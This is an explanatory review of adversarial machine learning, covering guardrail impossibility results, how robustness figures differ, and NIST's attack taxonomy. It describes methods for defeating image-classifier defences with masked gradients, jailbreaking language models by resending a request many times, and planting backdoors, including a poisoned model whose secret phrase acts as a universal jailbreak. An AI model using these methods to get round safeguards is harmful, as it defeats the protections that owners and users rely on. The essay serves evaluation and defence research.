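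Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the preprint's proof does not support that last step. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without settling it. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" cannot prove the statement, but it perfectly enforces a policy that forbids those prompts. The search program also has to run through the unacceptable prompts, so as written it needs a way to recognise them, as a perfect guardrail would.

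Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more exact condition for guards that check a model's outputs. A guard makes a mistake when it lets through an output that the policy forbids or blocks one that it allows. If the model can produce any string, a guard that makes no mistakes is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is not, because a program might first run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell in general whether it will. For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the exceptions and obtain a perfect guard.

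Whether a ban can be enforced exactly can depend on the defence. A monitor that watches the program run and can stop each action enforces the ban on deletion exactly by stopping the delete command, without having to predict anything.

Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. But a limit leaves only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones exists in principle. Amer and colleagues make the same point about outputs. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider limits on computation in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, and show that for some language models no efficient filter can tell certain adversarial prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot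 make it safe by themselves. Their result establishes that such models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them.

None of these results establishes how often a guardrail fails. Amer and colleagues point out that their result sets no minimum on the average error, so an imperfect guard could still make very few errors in ordinary use. A low average error is less reassuring when attackers search for the inputs the guard gets wrong. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however well the guard handles the other uses.

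Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST's announcement recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. In NIST's own framework, limiting damage and recovering quickly is resilience, which a system can have without being robust in Vassilev's sense.

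## 2017–2026: why robustness figures with the same name often cannot be compared

Most papers on defences report robust accuracy rather than claim the universal robustness that Vassilev has in mind. Robust accuracy depends on what the attacker knows and may change, how strong the attack is and how the experimenter counts the results, so the same model can receive very different scores that are all called robust accuracy.

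### One experiment, several percentages

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs *x*, with true labels *y*, for which

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *y* for every *r* in Δ,

where *f* is the classifier and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The definition keeps the original label, as the "corrupted instance" criterion does, so it assumes that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. Nobody can check every change to an image for a large network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still gets right. A better attack might find errors on some of those, so the count is only an upper bound. A certified defence supplies a lower bound.

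Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 450 after it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Attack success on the initially correct images | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Error under attack | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |

"Attack success rate" can mean either of the last two figures. CodeSOTA's *RobustBench CIFAR-10 Linf (AutoAttack)*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, defines it as 100 minus robust accuracy. That gives 55%, which includes 100 images that the model misclassified without an attack. The other definition counts only images that were classified correctly before the attack, so it can make a model look more resistant because it made more mistakes to begin with. Suppose a second model classifies 600 images correctly before the attack and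 450 after it. It has the same robust accuracy as the first model but looks twice as resistant, because the attack succeeds on only 25% of its initially correct images.

Accuracy figures can also have different denominators. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that one defence's reported accuracy of 32.8% was calculated only on images that the model classified correctly without an attack. Calculated that way, the first model's 45% would be 50%. In their own tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a wrong label chosen at random beforehand, because confusing two breeds of dog hardly matters. A model could therefore, in principle, misclassify every image while the attack's measured success rate was zero.

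Robust accuracy also depends on how an experimenter combines the results of several attacks. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and each of two attacks makes it fail on 300 of those 900, with 150 images in common. Either attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. Counting an image as correct only if the model withstands both attacks gives 45%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way, which suits a real attacker, who needs only one method that works.

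### What a budget of 8/255 allows

The set Δ usually contains all changes up to a fixed size, called the perturbation budget. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8.

The notation assumes that pixel values have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Some programs rescale them to run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so eight steps become 16/255. If someone copies 8/255 into such a program, the attacker gets only four steps and the defence looks more robust than it is. A twofold difference in the limit matters at this scale. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one adversarial training method gave a robust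 accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

A budget on each value also differs from a budget on the Euclidean distance, the root-sum-of-squares measure that smoothing certificates use. Papers write the first as ℓ∞ and the second as ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of

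√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

while the customary Euclidean budget is 0.5. The smaller number still permits some changes that the larger one forbids. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can spend it all on a single value and move it by 127 steps, whereas if he spreads it evenly he can move each value by only about 2.3 steps. A model that resists every change within one budget may therefore fail within the other.

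*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models. On CIFAR-10, their average robust accuracy is 53.44% with the ℓ∞ budget and 76.36% with the ℓ2 budget. The two groups contain different models, but Bunzel also considers the ℓ2 budget the weaker threat. A reader who saw both figures labelled only "robust accuracy on CIFAR-10" would attribute the whole difference to better defences.

Two distances labelled "ℓ2" can be in different units. Athalye and colleagues divide by the number of pixels to get a kind of average change per pixel. For an image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 becomes about 0.009 as a root mean square. Athalye and colleagues also report that one budget from a paper by Guo and colleagues is 0.05 as a root mean square but 0.01 under that paper's own normalisation.

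### What a white-box attacker knows

"White-box" means full knowledge of the system, but publications differ on what that includes. Athalye and colleagues give their white-box attacker the model's architecture, its weights and the details of the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the attacker the architecture, the weights and "any necessary additional information". NIST's taxonomy includes the training data. The usual attack on an image classifier uses the weights but no training data, so it is grey-box under NIST's definition, although the people who run it call it white-box.

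The disagreement has little practical effect on public benchmarks, because anyone can download the training images. It matters more for a model trained on a company's private records. If the company's testers had the weights but not the records, most researchers would call the test white-box, but a customer whose contract used NIST's definition could object.

Sources also disagree about how "white-box" relates to "adaptive". An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), which used the idea early, showed that a combination of several weak defences resists an "adaptive attacker" only slightly more, if at all, than the individual defences do. Athalye and colleagues specify that the attacker designs the attack after the defence is complete and is restricted only by the threat model. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category,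 but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against "adaptive black-box" attackers, which NIST's definition almost rules out.

Treating white-box and adaptive attacks as one category hides a common case, in which a tester has full access to a defended model but runs a standard attack that takes no account of the defence. The test is white-box because the tester has full access, but it is not adaptive because the attack was not tailored to the defence.

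Athalye and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers were using "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" in too many senses, and they declined to add another set of definitions. They suggested stating separately whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data and random choices, and, if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can query the model and what kind of answer it returns. This takes a few more lines than a label but would settle most of the disagreements above.

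### Defences that hid the gradient

The same paper is better known for its experiments. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless.

An attack on an image classifier normally uses the gradient of the model's loss to decide how to change the image. If the gradient gives no useful direction, the attack fails, even though some images within the perturbation budget would still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it, and they found a way round each of three types.

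| Type | Cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no usable slope, such as rounding | Run the real step forwards, but compute the gradient from a smooth approximation |
| Stochastic | Random choices each time the model runs | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of repeated computations | Restate the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

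They used these techniques to defeat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to each original paper's threat model. The table gives some of the results at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255).

| Defence | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
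| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% (of initially correct images) | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The better of these kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had made the model easier to attack. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

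In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, a black-box attack using adversarial images made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the weaker result must have a cause other than a lack of knowledge about the model. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among five signs of masked gradients. The others are that a one-step attack beats one with many steps, that random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, that allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker, and that attacks fall short of 100% success even when the perturbation is unlimited.

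Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report a trend among researchers of treating the five signs as a sufficient test of whether a defence depends on gradient masking. Some defences mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the signs might not cover every case.

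### Reporting rules and thirteen more defences

Carlini and others then drew up reporting rules in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The paper recommends, among other things, stating a precise threat model, reporting accuracy without an attack, trying several kinds of attack, including adaptive ones, and plotting attack success against the budget. It also advises against relying on the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a quick single-step attack. The paper does not treat completing its checklist as necessary or sufficient for a sound evaluation.

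A paper can complete the checklist without saying much. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through it item by item. Its entry for "State a precise threat model" describes properties of the defence, which has no detector or denoiser and does not mask gradients, but does not say what the attacker knows or how much the attacker may change.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. To check how good these tests were, they attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing each defence to illustrate a different idea. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most turned out to add no robustness over a baseline model. They sent their results to the original authors. All but one group replied,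 and all who did accepted that the attacks worked.

None of this required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues call the fault "methodological rather than technical", and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Other tests maximised a quantity that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even finding its maximum might not have produced an image that fooled the model.

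No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which makes it hard to compare many defences on equal terms.

### What RobustBench fixed

Croce and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the defences they compared. Their leaderboard, RobustBench, gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and fixes the budget for each dataset, for example 8/255 or a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Three use gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, does not.

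The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, models that make random choices and models that solve an optimisation problem for every input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradients. They make the figures more comparable but leave out some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues concede that randomness can improve robustness, and they promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test.

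Changing the attack alone had a large effect on measured robustness. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, reports that AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench also has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with any attack. The figures below come from its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a budget of 8/255 as it stood in April 2026, when the newest of its 99 entries dated from 2024.

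| Rank | Model | Without attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same, with an added operation called MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16 | A network with a "neural ODE" block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | The adversarially trained model from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
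| 99 | Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse ranks first by AutoAttack's figures but second by the leaderboard's other column. Bunzel uses AutoAttack's figures and therefore names it the most robust model, at 75.28%, while RobustBench ranks it below the model it modifies. RobustBench also places MeanSparse second on the harder dataset CIFAR-100, because a stronger attack cut its accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. The model from 2018 kept 47% accuracy against the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. That figure has since fallen to 44.04%, which shows that measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, even for a defence nobody has broken.

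Researchers can also change the standard test but keep its name. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and discloses that this raised its robustness figures by about half a percentage point. The difference is small but larger than the gap between fourth and fifth place on the leaderboard.

The drop in accuracy attributed to a defence also depends on which undefended models it is compared with. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ group classify an average of 87.49% of images correctly without an attack. That is 12 percentage points below the best undefended model, but 7.6 points below undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. A paper could report either figure as "the cost of robustness".

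A score of 100% may not be attainable, or even desirable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the top entry, examined the 2,629 test images that its model got wrong under attack. Based on a small study with human volunteers and the language model GPT-4, it classified 727 of the attacked images as invalid. For these images, the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows apparently failed. Leaving them out would raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 79.5%. The paper puts average human accuracy on attacked images at about 90%, so the model still trails people, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

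Fixing a threat model makes results comparable only within that threat model. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack for each model, they did worse than random guessing. Croce and colleagues also say that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in use.

### Attack success against language models

Experiments on image classifiers have a correct label, a measurable perturbation budget and a gradient to follow. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models largely lacks all three. Whether an answer is "harmful" is a matter of judgement. The attacker has no fixed budget, because developers want the model to refuse a dangerous request however it is worded. Gradients help less with text, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do, so language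 models have no real equivalent of AutoAttack. Researchers have nevertheless shown that several language-model defences were less robust than their original evaluations indicated.

Most papers in this area report an attack success rate, often for jailbreaks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of the attacker's goals that he achieves and not the share of his attacks that succeed. If he may try several times for each goal, the rate rises without any improvement in the attack. With a chance *p* of success per try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is

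1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack that works on 10% of tries works at least once in ten tries 65% of the time. Two papers could therefore report 10% and 65% for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether they count single tries or sets of ten.

The second figure also assumes that every request has the same 10% chance. If instead one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10% whether each request is tried once or ten times. A reader therefore cannot calculate the ten-try rate from the single-try average alone.

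Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in another published comparison. Huang and colleagues had tested two attacks on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for an established rival. They used one response per harmful request to test the rival. For their own attack, they collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the most promising. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

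Huang and colleagues had attributed the higher success rate to the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. When Chouldechova's group repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost every setting, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with randomness. More random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had previously had almost none, and repeating those requests 49 times made at least one success more likely.

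Repeating the same request is a hard attack to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with sampling set to be very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a new method needs to clearly outperform repetition to show that it adds much.

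The choice of requests matters just as much. Chu and colleagues meant their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. They also reported a success rate of over 80% on two OpenAI models for "political activities", despite OpenAI's ban on them. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that answering one of the ten requests in that category would clearly violate the policy. They consider seven others borderline and two harmless. The high success rate may show only that the models answered questions they were allowed to answer.

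Somebody must then decide which responses count as successes, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. If α is the true success rate, the judge reports on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The counts below reproduce their result for 100 responses from each system, half of them harmful.

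| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct judgements | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems and its overall accuracy is reported, because the judge may make more errors on one system than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's forms of refusal as a harmful answer, but seldom made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

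A judge can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe an output filter that works much like the judge. The filter blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged, and the judge is likely to miss the harmful answers that the filter misses, so the defence scores almost perfectly. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of the model's usefulness.

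Even a careful experiment may be impossible to repeat, because companies update their models without announcing it and a product may combine a model with filters that outsiders cannot see. Two researchers who test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems.

### Which errors better names would correct

Some of these discrepancies disappear once researchers say what they counted. Readers who know that the model classified 900 images correctly before the attack can convert a success rate of 50% into one of 55%. They can convert a budget just as easily if the paper gives the pixel scale.

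The comparison of 89% with 31% is harder to repair. A precise name such as "success in the best of 392 tries" would have made the mismatch obvious, but the figure for the rival attack would still be missing. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because, as they note, later researchers can seldom correct such results unless the original authors kept very detailed records.

Robustness figures can also differ because some attacks are weaker than others. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr's group studied, sets all but the largest outputs in each layer of a network to zero. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but Croce and colleagues got 18.5% with AutoAttack. They suspected gradient masking because Square Attack, which ignores gradients, had done much better than the gradient-based attacks. When they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts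 instead of one, the accuracy fell to 7.4%. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists a figure of 0.16% from Tramèr's group, but notes that it is for a different model with the same defence.

That note keeps readers from wrongly comparing the last two figures, which is the only way terminology helps here. The first three figures use the same definition of robust accuracy and the same white-box label. They differ because the later attacks were better, so an agreed glossary in 2020 would not have changed the 52.4%.

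"Adaptive" falls somewhere in between. If reviewers had held authors to the definition that Athalye and colleagues gave in 2018, they could have rejected an attack borrowed unchanged from an earlier paper. The authors would then have had to design a new attack, and the definition includes no method for doing so.

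## 2019–2026: NIST's attempt at a common vocabulary

An agreed glossary can ensure that two people who write "poisoning" mean the same thing. NIST has been working on one since 2019. It has published two drafts and two finished editions, and the meanings of several terms changed between versions.

### The draft of 2019

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) drew on about a dozen earlier papers, including three by the Berkeley group. Where definitions of a term conflicted, Tabassi and colleagues preferred recent, general and common ones. They took their structure from NIST's guide to risk assessment, in which an organisation identifies its threats, its vulnerabilities and the harm that could follow. In their taxonomy these became attacks, defences and consequences.

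Earlier authors had treated harm as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two, because the harm also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, Vassilev and colleagues report that Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. The consequence was a complete loss of service, although the users may only have wanted to change what it wrote.

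Some of the draft's 104 glossary entries needed more work. Tabassi and colleagues meant to leave out named algorithms but included the Fast Gradient Sign Method and the One Pixel Attack. They described gradient ascent as a way to find the minimum of a function, when it finds a maximum. More seriously, they extended membership inference to include finding out whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data. If a model were trained on a hospital's patient records, a woman whose record resembled them would then count as a member even if she had never been treated there. The glossary also had no entry for "backdoor" or "trojan", although *BadNets* had appeared two years earlier.

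NIST invited comments on its draft (NIST, 2019) until January 2020 but never finalised it. It withdrew the draft in March 2023, when a new one was ready.

### Three later versions

The table lists the main changes. It uses "supply chain" for the outside firms that provide data, models or code.

| Version | Basis of classification | Main additions | Dropped or renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, October 2019 | Attacks, defences, consequences | | |
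| Draft, March 2023 | Learning method and stage; attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge | Backdoor poisoning, property inference | Separate branches for defences and consequences; "oracle attacks" became "privacy attacks" |
| Edition, January 2024 | The same four, plus type of system (predictive or generative) | Prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, "abuse violations" | Separate section on memorisation |
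| Edition, March 2025 | The same five | Identifiers, misuse as an objective, a section on agents | "Abuse violations"; section on unsafe model files; "direct prompt injection" became part of "direct prompting attacks" |

In the March 2023 draft, Oprea and Vassilev again classified harm under the attacker's objectives and discussed each defence next to the attack it counters. This suits somebody planning defences better than somebody investigating an incident, who can see the damage but has to guess the motive. In 2019 a privacy violation was a confidentiality violation that exposed personal information, but from 2023 "privacy" was a wider term than "confidentiality" and included copying a model.

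NIST (2023) said it would probably publish updates as attacks, mitigations and terminology evolved. The next version appeared in January 2024 but has the same number as the draft, NIST AI 100-2e2023. A citation of "NIST's 2023 taxonomy" could therefore refer to either document, only one of which has a half on generative AI.

Several common formats for storing a model allow a file to run hidden code when somebody opens it. Vassilev and colleagues gave this "deserialization vulnerability" a section in the 2024 edition, but the 2025 edition has none. Its scope may explain the omission, since it covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves the rest to ordinary cybersecurity. But the 2025 edition also counts a model into which a supplier has put "malicious code" as model poisoning, and Vassilev's slides on the taxonomy, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025),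 still include unsafe files. It is therefore unclear whether a model file that runs hidden code is model poisoning or lies outside the field.

### From "abuse" to "misuse"

The 2024 edition lists "abuse violations" as one of four kinds of harm from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues drop that heading and add "misuse enablement" as a fourth objective for attacks on generative AI, alongside availability, integrity and privacy. An attacker with this objective wants to get round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

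The change from "abuse" to "misuse" also changed what the class covers. The 2025 index lists only one attack under misuse, direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker is an outsider and the victim is often the user. Replacing "abuse" with "misuse" in old records will therefore put some attacks in the wrong class.

Misuse also differs from the other objectives because it depends on the owner's rules. Suppose one person tricks a language model into writing a fraudulent email it would normally refuse to write, and another gets the same email from a model with no restrictions. Only the first has carried out an attack, though both emails do the same damage. The number of misuse attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often people use AI to cause harm. Vassilev and colleagues draw the line there because owners restrict different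 things but the methods of getting round the restrictions are much the same, so a taxonomy can classify the methods without settling which uses are harmful.

The document's terms do not yet fully reflect the change. The text uses "misuse enablement" where the index uses "misuse violations", and the keywords still include "abuse" but not "misuse".

### How to classify an attack in the 2025 edition

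A reader first decides whether the system is predictive (it assigns labels or numbers to its inputs) or generative (it produces text, images or other content). Vassilev and colleagues mention that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text.

If a hospital has a language model sort its letters into urgent and routine, a patient might reword a letter so that the model marks it urgent. For a predictive system this would be evasion, but the generative half of the index has no entry for evasion. Yet Vassilev and colleagues include an attack on chatbots in their section on evasion, which is in the predictive half. The attacker draws a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of typed characters, and the chatbot gives an answer it would refuse if the word were spelled out.

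The next step is to identify the attacker's objective. Availability, integrity and privacy apply to both predictive and generative AI, while misuse applies only to generative AI. The categories contain more attacks than they did when the Berkeley group had to invent an example of an availability attack on a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues have a class for such attacks, "energy-latency", in which the attacker submits inputs that take an unusual amount of time or power to process.

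The reader then identifies the capability the attack requires. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI, and three appear in both lists.

| Capability | Type of system | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | Both | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Control of the model | Both | Model poisoning; in generative AI, also fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals |
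| Query access | Both | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, direct prompting, privacy attacks that need no inside knowledge |
| Control of test data | Predictive | Evasion, triggering a backdoor |
| No control of labels ("label limit") | Predictive | Clean-label poisoning |
| Control of source code | Predictive | Backdoors planted by an outside firm that trains the model |
| Control of resources, such as web pages | Generative | Indirect prompt injection |

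The two lists classify similar powers differently. Choosing the input to an image classifier counts as control of test data, while choosing the input to a chatbot counts as query access. The generative list also omits control of source code, although a contractor could tamper with the program that trains a language model too.

The remaining criteria for classifying attacks are the stage of the attack and the attacker's knowledge. Attacks on a finished model also have different names in the two halves, "deployment-time" in the predictive half and "inference-time" in the generative half.

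Finally, the reader looks up an identifier, which is NISTAML followed by a number. The index has 36 entries for attacks but only 23 different identifiers, because some attacks appear more than once. In his slides, Vassilev gives several reasons for adding identifiers: they let people refer to a particular attack and its mitigations, help companies build products that check compliance, and could support an interface through which other software consults the taxonomy.

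### One backdoor, several identifiers

Backdoor attacks are a good test of the scheme because the attacker acts at two stages. When the sticker makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the attacker's objective is to violate integrity. Vassilev and colleagues write that only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data, but they also describe ways to plant a backdoor without altering the training data. The table applies their scheme to five methods.

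| How the attacker plants the backdoor | Capability, besides control of test data | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adds stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", to the training data | Training data | .023, backdoor poisoning |
| Adds pictures with stickers but cannot choose the labels | Training data, with label limit | .021, clean-label backdoor |
| Sends a malicious update to a model that many users train together | Model | .026, model poisoning |
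| Supplies a finished model that contains the backdoor | Model | .051, model poisoning |
| Tampers with the training program | Source code | .023 or .051 |

The last row has two possible answers because Vassilev and colleagues discuss control of source code both as a way to plant a backdoor and as a supply-chain problem.

All five methods can produce the same misread stop sign. The different identifiers are useful to a defender, because .023 points to the data and .051 to the supplier. But an engineer who finds the fault in a finished model cannot choose an identifier without knowing how the fault got there, and may never find out.

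For generative AI, the index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, but not under misuse. However, Vassilev and colleagues also describe a poisoned language model in which a secret phrase works as a "universal jailbreak". This backdoor enables misuse.

### Where the identifiers disagree

The numbers in NIST's attack identifiers seem to indicate the attacker's objective. NISTAML.01 stands for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse, and each attack adds another digit. However, five of the 23 attack identifiers also appear under an objective that does not match their number. Only prompt injection (.018), which has an availability number, appears under all four objectives. A program that read the objective from the number would record every prompt injection, including jailbreaks, as an attack on availability.

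Vassilev and colleagues assign identifiers to two kinds of poisoning by different rules. Model poisoning is .011 when it harms availability, .026 when it harms integrity, and .051 when it comes through a supplier. Clean-label poisoning is .012 whether it harms availability or integrity. Either rule would work if they applied it throughout. With both in use, someone reading a log can identify the harm from .026 but not from .012.

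The index lists the supply chain, NISTAML.05, alongside attackers' objectives, although it is a route of attack rather than an objective. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manipulates the randomness in a network's training so that the network does badly on certain classes. The harm resembles that of integrity attacks elsewhere in the taxonomy, but the identifier, .051, indicates only the route.

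Some identifiers lead to the wrong passage or to none. The index lists .037, "Training Data Attacks", as a privacy attack on generative AI. In the text, however, .037 marks a passage headed "Training-time attacks", which covers data poisoning and model poisoning and does not mention leaks. Training data extraction is under .038. A company that looked up .037 for defences against leaks would instead find a discussion of poisoned web pages. This looks like an editing slip, because the headings are so similar.

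Conversely, the identifiers .016 and .017 mark passages on how indirect prompt injection can disrupt a service but are missing from the index. Other attacks have no identifier, including attribute inference and fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Black-box evasion has its own identifier, .025, in addition to the general one for evasion, .022, but white-box evasion has only the general one.

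### Where the definitions disagree

The numbering would be fairly easy to fix, but conflicting definitions would be harder, because correcting a definition could change the meaning of documents that already rely on it.

For example, the glossary uses "trojan" for both a tampered model and a backdoor pattern, so in the sticker attack the trojan could be the altered network or the sticker. The wording of the main text fits the network better. Vassilev and colleagues write there of attackers "inserting trojan functionality" into the components of a system, and of a "Trojan trigger", which would be redundant if the trojan were the pattern. The ambiguity matters in a contract, because a supplier who promises a product without trojans might have inspected the model, or might only have searched the training pictures for odd stickers. The second check would miss a backdoor that somebody had put directly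 into the weights.

The definition of poisoning has a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage and include model poisoning among them, but they also describe model poisoning as an attempt to modify "the trained ML model" directly. The two statements often agree, as when many users train a model together and each malicious update arrives during training. They conflict when an attacker takes a finished model, alters its weights by hand and passes it on. This fits the description of model poisoning, but it happens after training, so it falls outside the definition of poisoning. One could stretch "training stage" to cover everything before deployment, but a customer who guarded only the training run would still be exposed to this attack.

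The 2025 edition uses "targeted" in both of the senses that had already caused confusion by 2018. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, while targeted evasion makes the model give a chosen wrong answer.

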